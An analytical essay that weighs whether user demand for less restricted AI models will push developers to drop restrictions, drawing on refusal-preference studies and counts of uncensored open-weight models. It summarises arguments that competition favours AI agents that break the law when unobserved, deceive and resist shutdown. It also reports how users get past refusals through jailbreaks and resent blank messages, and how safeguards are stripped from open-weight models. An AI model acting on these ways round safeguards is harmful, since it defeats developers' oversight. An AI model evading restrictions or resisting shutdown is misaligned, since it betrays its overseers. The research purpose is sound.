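# Demand for Less Restricted AI Models as a Test of Whether Restricted AI Agents Survive Competition

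## The claim that competition removes restrictions, and how demand can test it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems limit what their products will do for users. A chatbot may refuse to write an erotic story or explain how to make methamphetamine, even when a paying customer asks. Any such limit is a restriction, whether the developer trains it into the model, writes it into the model's standing instructions or enforces it with a separate filter that checks the answers.

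Some researchers expect competition to gradually remove restrictions on AI systems. They reason that users will move to systems that simply obey them, so developers will have to drop their restrictions or lose customers. Some less restricted systems are already for sale and others are free to download, so this expectation can be compared with what people choose.

### What developers restrict, and how users get round it

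The large developers differ in how they restrict their models. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) summarises four policies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a "Model Spec" in which some rules bind everyone and lower-level behaviour can be adjusted. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude similarly separates "hard constraints" from behaviour that users, and the businesses that build on Claude, can change. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI, which makes Grok, puts more weight on user control, within legal and safety guardrails. Restriction is therefore a matter of degree, and all four companies sell models that are neither fully restricted nor unrestricted.

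Some of these limits are content restrictions, which govern what material a model will produce, such as sexual text or instructions for a crime. Others are conduct restrictions, which govern what an AI agent may do to other people while it works for its user. An agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, rather than only answering. A conduct restriction might stop it from lying to the seller in a negotiation or breaking into a competitor's server. The line between the two kinds is sometimes blurry, since a fraudulent email is only text when a model writes it for someone else to send, but becomes an act against the recipient when an agent sends it.

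The difference between content and conduct restrictions matters because they affect different people. Someone who wants an erotic story and can't get it is often the only person the restriction affects. When an agent won't lie to a seller, the user loses a possible gain and the seller avoids being harmed. Most of the available evidence about demand concerns content restrictions, while the argument about competition is mainly about conduct.

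Users have several ways to avoid refusals, or responses in which a model declines a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a restricted model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recounts that within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to tell them how to build a bomb and hotwire a car. An open-weight model gives users a more thorough method, because anyone can download its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), run it on their own machine and alter it. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses. Users can also go to a company that advertises fewer limits.

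### The selection argument

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, sets out the case that competition will favour weakly restricted agents. He imagines firms giving AI agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints, conditions the agent must respect whatever its goal is. He calls the story speculative and far from certain, and its logic has four steps.

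1. Agents will vary. Different users will set different side-constraints, and some less responsible firms will swap "don't break the law" for "don't get caught breaking the law".
2. An agent with weaker side-constraints has more options. It may seldom break the law, but when breaking the law would pay and nobody would notice, it does better than an agent that can't.
3. Firms and governments adopt the agents that work best, and firms with worse designs copy the better ones.
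4. New agents resemble the old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs. Whatever trait helped an agent succeed therefore carries over and accumulates.

If all four hold, weak side-constraints become normal even though no one intended that. Hendrycks considers this natural selection in the strict sense. The steps above meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified (variation among individuals, resemblance between generations, and different rates of spread). Those conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks's examples include web browsers, where Chrome spread by serving users better and its rivals ended up imitating it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues more briefly that competition among developers will determine which traits of AI systems become more common.

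He also expects successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, and he thinks humans could lose control of their future as a result. Only his claim about side-constraints is relevant here. He makes a weaker claim about the strength of the effect than his title suggests. He takes selection as assured given Lewontin's conditions, but thinks its intensity is uncertain and depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many varieties there are and how fierce the competition is. He also allows that global coordination could stop the process.

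The second step relies on extra options never leaving an agent worse off, which is true only if the agent chooses well among its options and everyone else behaves as they would have anyway. Agents do not always choose well. In a simulated tournament of ten agents in *MemeEconomy* (2026), those with the fewest harmful choices finished on top, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. Other people may also behave differently. A counterparty who can see that an agent is unable to cheat may be more willing to cooperate with it, which is the starting point of Ao and Wu's model. Neither point refutes Hendrycks, because a more capable agent should choose better and many counterparties won't know whether an agent is able to cheat.

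The most direct reply to the third step comes from *The Selfish Machine?*, in which Boudry and Friederich compare competition among AI systems to breeding rather than to wild nature. Dogs have gone through generations of ruthless selection, and many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way, while breeders who wanted aggression got fighting dogs. They argue that markets work in a similar way, with survival depending on what consumers and regulators select for. Flying became much safer during decades of hard competition between airlines, partly because passengers punish unsafe carriers. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also grew safer.

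This is a good reply to the claim that competition in itself breeds ruthlessness, though it fits aviation better than AI agents. A passenger who pays for a safe airline is buying safety for herself, whereas a firm whose agent misleads suppliers is not itself misled and could easily prefer such an agent. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor's neighbours also bear risks, but there Boudry and Friederich point to safety standards so strict that some analysts call them excessive, and buyers alone may not have produced those standards.

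Still, the reply turns a question about evolution into one about customers. Hendrycks himself treats a product's success as a kind of fitness, with products in greater demand spreading further and faster. Market selection here means that products that serve buyers better gain share while the others shrink or copy them. If buyers do the selecting, what they want, and how badly they want it, is evidence about what will survive.

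Selection could act in two ways that such a test might miss. First, AI systems might come to reproduce without anyone choosing them. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and set the criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that today's systems have been under total domestication for their whole existence, though he also would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Sales figures are evidence about breeder scenarios but provide almost none about ecosystem scenarios. Second, the buyers themselves compete. A firm with a scrupulous agent might never want a different one and still go bankrupt against a rival with an unscrupulous one, and the restricted agent would then disappear with the firm. Data on switching would not show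 this until late.

### Whether competition washes out the choices developers make

In *The importance of AI character* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson consider the same problem from the developers' side. They define "character" as the stable dispositions that shape how an AI system handles ethically significant situations, including what it refuses, how honest it is and when it pushes back. They think the choice of character is among the most important decisions AI companies make. They also raise the main objection to this view, which is that competition will erase the effect of those choices.

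According to the objection, profit, user satisfaction and military power may push companies toward maximally helpful systems, toward systems that never refuse in some settings (military ones, for example) and perhaps toward flattery. Competition may instead lead companies to let every customer adjust the system's character, particularly if open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. Users who want something badly enough will also ignore the system's objections or get around them by jailbreaking, dividing a task into innocent-looking pieces, rewriting the standing instructions or fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples). MacAskill and Davidson call these considerations strong and accept that they narrow the range of possible characters considerably, but they make four replies.

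They argue that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same industry, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ from each other. Only a handful of companies may build the most powerful systems, perhaps just one at the crucial time, and if progress is very fast, competition may not have time to eliminate choices that slightly reduce profit. Users' preferences also leave companies room to choose. Someone who asks an AI system how to decide on a vote often has only weak views about what makes a good answer and would accept many kinds.

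They also expect some changes to do a lot of good without making a system much less competitive. Constitutional crises are rare, so market pressure hardly shapes how a system behaves in one, yet that behaviour could matter enormously. Mildly annoying behaviour, such as nudging users to reflect on their values, won't make many of them switch.

Public expectations of AI are also path-dependent. They are not yet settled, and the systems people meet first will shape them. Attitudes could stabilize with people horrified when an AI system helps with something unethical, or with people regarding AI as a tool and accepting its use for anything legal. People could likewise come to accept or reject fine-tuning that removes ethical limits. Regulation, training data, the habits of company staff and the use of one generation of AI to build the next all tend to preserve what came before.

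Their last reply is that governments will make demands of AI systems once those systems are powerful enough to threaten them. By default, governments will do this haphazardly and will sideline companies or take them over. Working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful actors would accept could avoid some of that and smooth the transition.

In the last reply, MacAskill and Davidson concede that strong outside pressure is coming, from states rather than customers, and say how to prepare for it. Only the first three replies bear on whether restrictions survive in a market, and MacAskill and Davidson support those with examples and plausible reasoning rather than measurements. One could try to measure how loose the constraints are.

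Both sides appeal to rarity but draw opposite conclusions from it. Hendrycks grants that an agent free to break the law may not do so often, but thinks the rare occasions will decide the competition. MacAskill and Davidson think that certain occasions are so rare that they will barely affect the market. They can't both be right about the same occasions. Which of them is right depends on how much the user loses from a rare refusal, and this is easier to see when the user's choice is written as a sum.

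### When a user leaves

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an ordinary request is worth 1 to a user when a restricted model handles it. The restriction blocks a share q of the user's requests, and the user loses l on each blocked request. The restriction also benefits the user by an average of b per request. It might prevent an expensive mistake, or make other people more willing to deal with the user's agent.

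A less restricted model blocks nothing but is less capable. The capability gap, g, is how far the best less restricted model lags behind the best restricted one, expressed here as value lost per request. Switching also requires learning the new system, moving files, and perhaps buying hardware. Spread over all the user's future requests, this burden is k per request.

Staying is then worth 1 − q × l + b per request, and leaving is worth 1 − g − k. The user leaves when leaving is worth more, which is to say when

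q × l > g + k + b

Suppose l = 1, so that a blocked request loses the user the value of one ordinary request. Suppose also that 95% of users have 0.5% of their requests blocked, 4% have 5% blocked, and the remaining 1% (people who write erotica for a living, or test computer systems for security holes) have 40% blocked. Which users leave depends on the total on the right-hand side.

| g + k + b | Users with q = 0.5% (95% of all) | Users with q = 5% (4% of all) | Users with q = 40% (1% of all) | Share of all users who leave |
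|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | stay | stay | leave | 1% |
| 2% | stay | leave | leave | 5% |
| 0.3% | leave | leave | leave | 100% |

At any total between 5% and 0.5%, the same one user in twenty leaves, but just below 0.5% everyone does. A small, steady trade in uncensored models could therefore stay small, or restricted models could lose nearly all their users soon after the capability gap closes. To tell which is more likely, we need some idea of g, k and b as well as a count of the people who have already left.

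Complaints are also a poor guide, because a small share of users receives many of the refusals. If everyone in the example makes the same number of requests, the 1% with the most blocked requests account for about 37% of all refusals, so a developer who reads the angriest feedback will hear mostly from people unlike its typical customer.

Much depends on the assumption that l = 1. If the user can reword a request and get an answer within a minute, l might be 0.1, and the pressure to leave falls by 90%. If a refusal halts an agent in the middle of a long job, l could be very large. If one step in a thousand is blocked, and each block sets the user back a hundred times as much as an ordinary refusal, q × l = 10%, the same as blocking one ordinary request in ten. The disagreement about rarity therefore depends on the size of l. Hendrycks needs l to be large enough to make up for a tiny q. MacAskill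 and Davidson need it to stay modest for most paying customers, which seems plausible for refusals in a constitutional crisis but much less so for refusals to lie when lying could win a firm a contract.

### Why many users of uncensored models never leave

Users can mostly use more than one model, though the condition so far assumes they have to choose one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly use several at once. It also found that some new models mainly bring in new users while others mainly take demand from competitors, so a new model's popularity does not by itself show that a rival lost demand.

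The calculation changes if a user can use both kinds of model. Let g be 8%, k 1% and b 1%, which add up to the 10% in the table's top row. A user with 5% of her requests blocked won't leave the restricted model, because she would lose 10% and recover only 5%. But if she keeps it and sends only the blocked requests to an uncensored model, she still recovers the 5%. She loses 1% to setup, and less than half a percent from using a weaker model without the benefit of the restriction on one request in twenty. Her total loss is less than 1.5%, so using both models is clearly worthwhile.

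Among the heaviest users, someone with 40% of requests blocked also gains more by splitting requests between the old and new models (about 35%) than by leaving the old one (30%), provided that keeping the old model costs little. For the 95% of users with few blocked requests, the set-up cost exceeds what they would gain, so they keep using only the old model.

The uncensored model now has 5% of users and 0.6% of requests, and the restricted developer has lost no customers. The uncensored model has a niche, meaning a lasting minority share of use that does not displace the main product. Counts of downloads, accounts or forum members would make this niche look bigger than it is, and any of them could grow rapidly while restricted models kept nearly all the work.

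A person typing questions can easily split them between two windows. Splitting is presumably harder for an agent that runs a company's purchasing from start to finish, because the blocked step comes in the middle and a second agent would need the same accounts, files and history as the first. If so, the niche effect protects conduct restrictions less than content restrictions, and evidence about erotica and chatbots will overstate how well restricted agents survive competition.

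### Five predictions

If competition is removing restrictions through the choices of buyers, several things ought to be visible, and each could turn out false.

1. Refusals drive users away. People who meet more refusals should stop using a product more often than similar people who meet fewer. Irritation on its own isn't enough, since people can grumble for years about a product they keep using.

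2. Less restricted products gain share, and do not merely grow in number. When the whole market is expanding quickly, uncensored models can multiply while their portion of total use stays flat or shrinks. Share of requests or of spending is the better measure, given how many people use both.

3. Buyers pay for fewer restrictions. They might pay in money, or by accepting a weaker model at the same price. A free download shows curiosity and perhaps not much else, whereas a subscription gives at least a rough idea of what blocked requests are worth to the subscriber.

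4. Tightening loses users for good. When a developer adds a restriction, some users should go and not return. If they drift back within weeks, they looked at the alternatives and found that g + k + b was larger than they had thought.

5. Surviving mainstream models become less restricted. This could happen without any visible departures, because a developer may loosen its model for fear of losing users it hasn't lost yet. It is also the easiest prediction to misread. A developer that gets better at telling a chemistry student from a poisoner will refuse less often without having given up any limit it cares about, so the test is whether the limits themselves move. If MacAskill and Davidson are right that the constraints are loose, the big models should also go on differing from one another, with some staying noticeably stricter for years and keeping their customers anyway.

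## What a refusal costs the developer

The first prediction was that refusals drive users away. There is plenty of evidence that people dislike refusals, and some that they are less likely to continue a conversation after one. It is much harder to find out whether they then stop using the product, which is what would really hurt the developer.

### How people judge a refusal

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier separates ethical refusals, in which the model declines because the request seems unsafe, illegal or improper, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks something it needs, such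 as live data on the price of gold.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons (ties are common), while ethical refusals won 8% overall and 4% against an ordinary answer. Technical refusals won 16% overall and 13% against an ordinary answer. Length could explain part of the gap, since Arena voters favour longer responses and refusals tend to be short. After adjusting for length, the models involved and how closely the response matched the prompt, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

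Voters were a little more forgiving when the request was clearly bad. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, crime and similar subjects. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. The unflagged prompts made up 70% of those refused and included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. So a developer could probably drop many of its most unpopular refusals without giving up the restrictions it cares about.

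An Arena vote is weak evidence about whether a user would leave an assistant that refuses, though. Both responses are already on the screen, and the voter gives up nothing by picking the one that complied. In the switching condition, this makes the capability gap and the effort of switching both close to zero, which is seldom true for someone choosing an assistant for daily use. Arena visitors also choose to take part, and some are probably there to see what the models will refuse.

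The way a model refuses also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight responses each. Every request looked harmless, such as one for classic jokes. Participants adopted either an innocent motive for the request (the jokes are for a coffee-table book) or a bad one (they are for offending people). The chatbot then answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, refused and offered a safer topic, or gave what the researchers call partial compliance, a general answer that leaves out the usable details without saying so.

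Participants liked full answers best, whether their assigned motive was good or bad. They rated flat refusals lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Partial compliance lowered those ratings less than half as much, and refusals with a reason or an alternative fell in between. A developer can therefore keep a content restriction and lose much less goodwill if the model partially complies instead of flatly refusing.

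How much less is uncertain, because nobody in the experiment needed the answer. A vague reply may satisfy someone who is playing a part and moves on to the next question, but someone who wanted the details will notice that they are missing and may be more annoyed by the evasion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations run over several turns and that they could not check whether participants stuck to their roles.

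Explaining refusals also seems to help only up to a point. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each had 18 interactions with a system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer, with or without an explanation. Some of its answers were correct and others were deliberately false. Explanations made participants more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also preferred the false answers to the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

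That experiment concerns a model that can't answer because it found too little information or conflicting information, rather than one that could answer but refuses. Arena votes suggest that people react worse to the second kind of refusal, so the benefit of explaining may not carry over. Participants also rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did, which is some evidence against the idea that refusing earns trust.

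Recent models still tend to refuse on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal that Arena voters punished most. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly by citing ethics rather than company policy or a lack of ability. The models complied fully or partly with 21% of the prompts, but because the researchers chose the prompts for being harmful, this figure doesn't measure how often models refuse ordinary users.

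### Whether people write again

Conversation logs are more direct evidence of behaviour, but simply comparing refused and answered users overstates the effect of a refusal, because people who send risky prompts tend to end conversations sooner whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared similar cases.

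His method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. In one log, ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 contain the same word-for-word request for a synopsis in which the heroine of *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone decides which users are refused, any difference between what they and the other users do next is the effect of the refusal.

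Kireyev's procedure runs as follows.

1. He takes a log of conversations with one model, and a second language model labels each first response as a refusal or not.
2. He keeps only the conversations that open with a risky prompt, meaning one to which OpenAI's moderation tool gives a score above 0.01. This is a low bar, which 39% of GPT-4o's conversations in an ordinary sample of traffic cleared, but most of the useful variation lies above it.
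3. He converts each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers, and adds the moderation score. This identifies conversations that began in nearly the same way.
4. He records whether the user sent another message, and compares refused conversations with answered ones that began alike.

Let T be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. Let Y(1) be 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same thing after an answer. The quantity he wants is

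the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over conversations with T = 1

Y(0) is whether a refused user would have written again after an answer. Nobody can observe this, so Kireyev predicts it from the users who got answers. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, he predicted a 29% chance that the user would have written again. The user did not, so the conversation counts as a loss of 29 percentage points. He averages these differences over all 5,943 refused conversations with that model. He then corrects for prediction errors using answered conversations, giving most weight to those the model had been likely to refuse. He estimates that refusals lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

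This works only if nothing outside the measured content of the prompt affects both the refusal and the user's next move. It would fail, for example, if the model reacted to signs of a jailbreak that aren't reflected in the 1,024 numbers, and people who attempt jailbreaks are unusually persistent. Kireyev calculates that in six of the thirteen cases he could measure well, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. In the other cases, a weaker factor could overturn it.

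The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demonstration site where visitors in 2023 could choose among many models, and WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Together they gave him 15 models. Four GPT models appear in both collections, which makes 19 combinations of model and collection, and 13 of these had enough data for a precise estimate. For WildChat he used a sample of ordinary traffic and a larger sample of only risky prompts, but the estimates from both samples cover only risky prompts.

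| Model | Log | Change in the chance of another message (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, ordinary sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
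| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, ordinary sample | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base model) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

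The first seven rows show a statistically significant loss. The other six don't, but not all of them are good evidence that refusals are harmless. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it, and there could easily be real losses for Koala-13b and for GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample. The results for GPT-4.1-mini and for GPT-4o-mini in ordinary traffic are more convincing because their intervals are narrow and close to zero. The same is true of Llama-13b, but it is a raw model without the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse, so its result has little bearing on commercial products.

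Measuring the loss in percentage points can also exaggerate the differences between models, because many of these conversations would have ended anyway. Kireyev's error analysis implies that only about 10% of the refused users in GPT-4o's risky sample would have written again if the model had answered. The loss of 2.9 points is therefore 29% of the follow-up messages that answers would have brought. For the January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, the loss of 9.8 points is about 32%. Across the seven significant cases, a refusal removed between a quarter and a half of these messages.

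Kireyev had a language model sort 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that weren't empty, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after an answer. He concludes that his estimates understate how much refusals reduce satisfied use, since many of the people who continue are arguing with the model. That seems right, but these people are also evidence against users leaving, because they are still trying to get what they want from the same product. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. Sending a blank message took one keypress and made the model respond again. In a spot check, the new response frequently contained what the model had just refused, so getting past the refusal took the user very little effort.

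The study has serious limits as a guide to today's market. The newest model in it dates from April 2025. Both logs come from free sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying his numbers to consumer products. He looks only at English prompts and measures only whether the user sends another message. A user who stops may have given up on AI systems, switched to a different one, or taken a break. The strictest models are also the hardest to study by this method. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for a reliable comparison.

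### From one refusal to a whole product

Even if a refusal makes a user much less likely to continue a conversation, refusals can have little effect on the product overall, because most conversations contain none. Suppose a refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, and 1% of conversations contain one. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 contain a refusal and 100 fewer continue, an overall drop of 0.1 percentage points.

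Kireyev's data allow the same calculation for a real model. In the ordinary WildChat traffic, GPT-4o refused a risky opening prompt in 540 of 14,848 conversations, or 3.6%. If each refusal raised the chance of the conversation ending by 7.6 percentage points, those refusals ended about 41 conversations, an overall loss of 0.28 points. Because the 7.6-point estimate is uncertain, the overall loss could be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 0.5 points. GPT-4o-mini refused more often, in 6.4% of conversations, but its estimated overall loss was only 0.06 points and may have been zero. These estimates exclude refusals of prompts below the risk threshold, whose effect Kireyev did not estimate.

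The result depends heavily on how often models refuse in ordinary use, and good current figures are scarce. In ordinary WildChat traffic, refusals made up 4.2% of labelled responses from GPT-4o and 5.7% from GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, and 1.9% from GPT-4.1-mini in the spring and summer of 2025. Ethical refusals made up 2.66% of the Arena responses that Pasch classified, and technical refusals another 3.21%. The WildChat rates also include some refusals for lack of ability, so the rates due to restrictions are lower. These figures are more than a year old and come from sites with unusual users, so they are only a rough guide to how often a mainstream assistant refuses a subscriber in late 2026.

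Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how refusals and response quality together affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more than open-weight ones but still had larger shares because their responses were better. Their strictness did let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts, and Kireyev and Vitorino find that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase the proprietary models' share. These results fit a niche demand for less restricted models better than a general move away from restricted ones, although the shares were estimated from votes rather than sales.

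However, a loss of 0.1 points is small only if its effect mostly ends with the conversation. If every user who broke off a conversation because of a refusal also left the product for good, each conversation would carry a 0.1% chance of losing the user. Someone who has 300 conversations a year would then have a 1 − 0.999^300 = 26% chance of leaving within the year. If only one in a hundred of the broken-off conversations led to a lost user, that chance would be 0.3%. The same measurement of what happens after a refusal is compatible with either figure.

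Most of these users probably don't leave for good, though the evidence is indirect. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly recruited from technology forums. The two most common frustrations were content filtering and false answers. But of the 170 who gave complete details of their use, 82.4% used at least two assistants. People who use several assistants can split their requests between them instead of leaving, although already knowing a second assistant could make it easier to drop the first one later. Frequent users from technology forums are also probably more willing than most people to use several assistants.

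### Why a role-play platform faces a different sum

Character and companion apps let people talk to invented characters, often for hours and sometimes about sex or violence. Many of these apps pay to use someone else's model instead of building their own. Their users send more prompts that a restricted model might refuse than users of a general assistant do, so the share of refused conversations may be much higher.

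Kireyev's risky samples give some sense of what happens when such prompts are the normal traffic. The November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo refused 16.3% of opening prompts in its sample and lost 13.4 points per refusal, for an overall loss of 2.2 points. That is about eight times GPT-4o's loss in ordinary traffic. Not all of that gap comes from the prompts, since the two models differ in other ways, but the refusal rate clearly differs.

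Long conversations make it more likely that a user will encounter a refusal. If a model refuses 1% of the time and a user sends 100 messages in an evening, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, assuming that refusals occur independently. A refusal can also do more damage in a story than in a list of factual questions, where the user can skip to the next question. In a story, the character suddenly switches to impersonal, corporate language, and the user may have to rewrite the last few turns to restore the character's voice.

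The platform also has fewer ways to respond. A business that reaches a model through a provider's interface can sometimes adjust its filters, as with Gemini, contrary to Kireyev's claim that it has no means of tuning refusals. But it can't retrain a proprietary model, and if the permitted adjustments aren't enough, it has to tolerate the refusals or move to another model. One purchasing manager could then take thousands of users' requests elsewhere. Developers may therefore feel pressure to loosen content restrictions mainly from business customers like these, even if hardly any individual subscribers cancel over a refusal.

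A role-play platform doesn't necessarily lose more from each refusal. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 in the risky sample. People who regularly send risky prompts may be used to refusals and know how to get round them, or they may have been less likely to continue anyway. Neither log comes from a role-play platform, so the size of the loss there is still a guess, but the platforms could measure it from their own records. Kireyev estimates that labelling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

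## Uncensored open-weight models: supply, downloads and use

The second prediction was that less restricted products would gain share. Uncensored open-weight models are one such product. Role-play platforms frustrated by a provider's refusals can switch to them, as can anyone with a reasonably good home computer. They look like the easiest of these products to count because most are on public websites that show download figures. The counts are large and have risen quickly, but they are mostly counts of files, and estimating how many people use the models takes some work.

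### From maker to application

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers altered 21 leading models and got past the safeguards of all of them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) follows such models from the people who alter them to the software that uses them. The company searched Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models, with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches.

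That left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were originals, meaning models whose refusals the publisher had removed, and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 training datasets. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so nobody knows how many repositories it misclassified.

Original uncensored models and their compressed copies mostly come from different accounts. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also did this. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine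 each. Everyone else's originals average about two. Three accounts produced 52% of all the copies. The largest of them takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page.

The last stage is an application. Many developers get their model through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on the user's own machine with a single command. 10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of them, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of models, called Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, largely because Ollama's library includes it. Commercial models spread the same way. Hobbyists made 73 copies of a Dolphin model that the company Venice.ai had commissioned.

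General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), an average of about seven each. More than a third of the stars belong to the 109 applications that use one maker's models. The 92 applications for erotic role-play and storytelling average fewer than four stars. Most of these projects probably have very few users besides their authors.

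10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of harmless material. In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security professionals manually reviewed 1,045 GitHub repositories. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models, most of them for benign purposes, and judged 14 (6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. The malicious share may have grown between the two searches, but they also used different keywords, and the 25% is a rough estimate from an unchecked classifier.

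### Five counts that measure different things

Lin and colleagues also counted the models. They labelled a small set by hand, then used it to train a program to identify other models on Hugging Face that lacked safeguards, based on each model's description, the model it was altered from and the data used to alter it. By July 2025 the program had identified 11,598 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a simpler keyword search that ended in September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories.

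More than 6,000 models have been altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote an automated tool for removing refusals, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by The Irish Times, 2026).

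| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and datasets | 12,360, of which 3,471 originals | Not given |
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Text models that match keywords such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
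| WXXI News | To 2026 | Models altered by one technique | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Late 2025 to May 2026 | Models made with his tool | Over 3,500 | 13 million, by his own account |

The 179 million figure is the average multiplied by the number of models. It is four times Sokhansanj's total, although the two searches ended only about two months apart, so the gap owes more to the choice of definition than to any trend.

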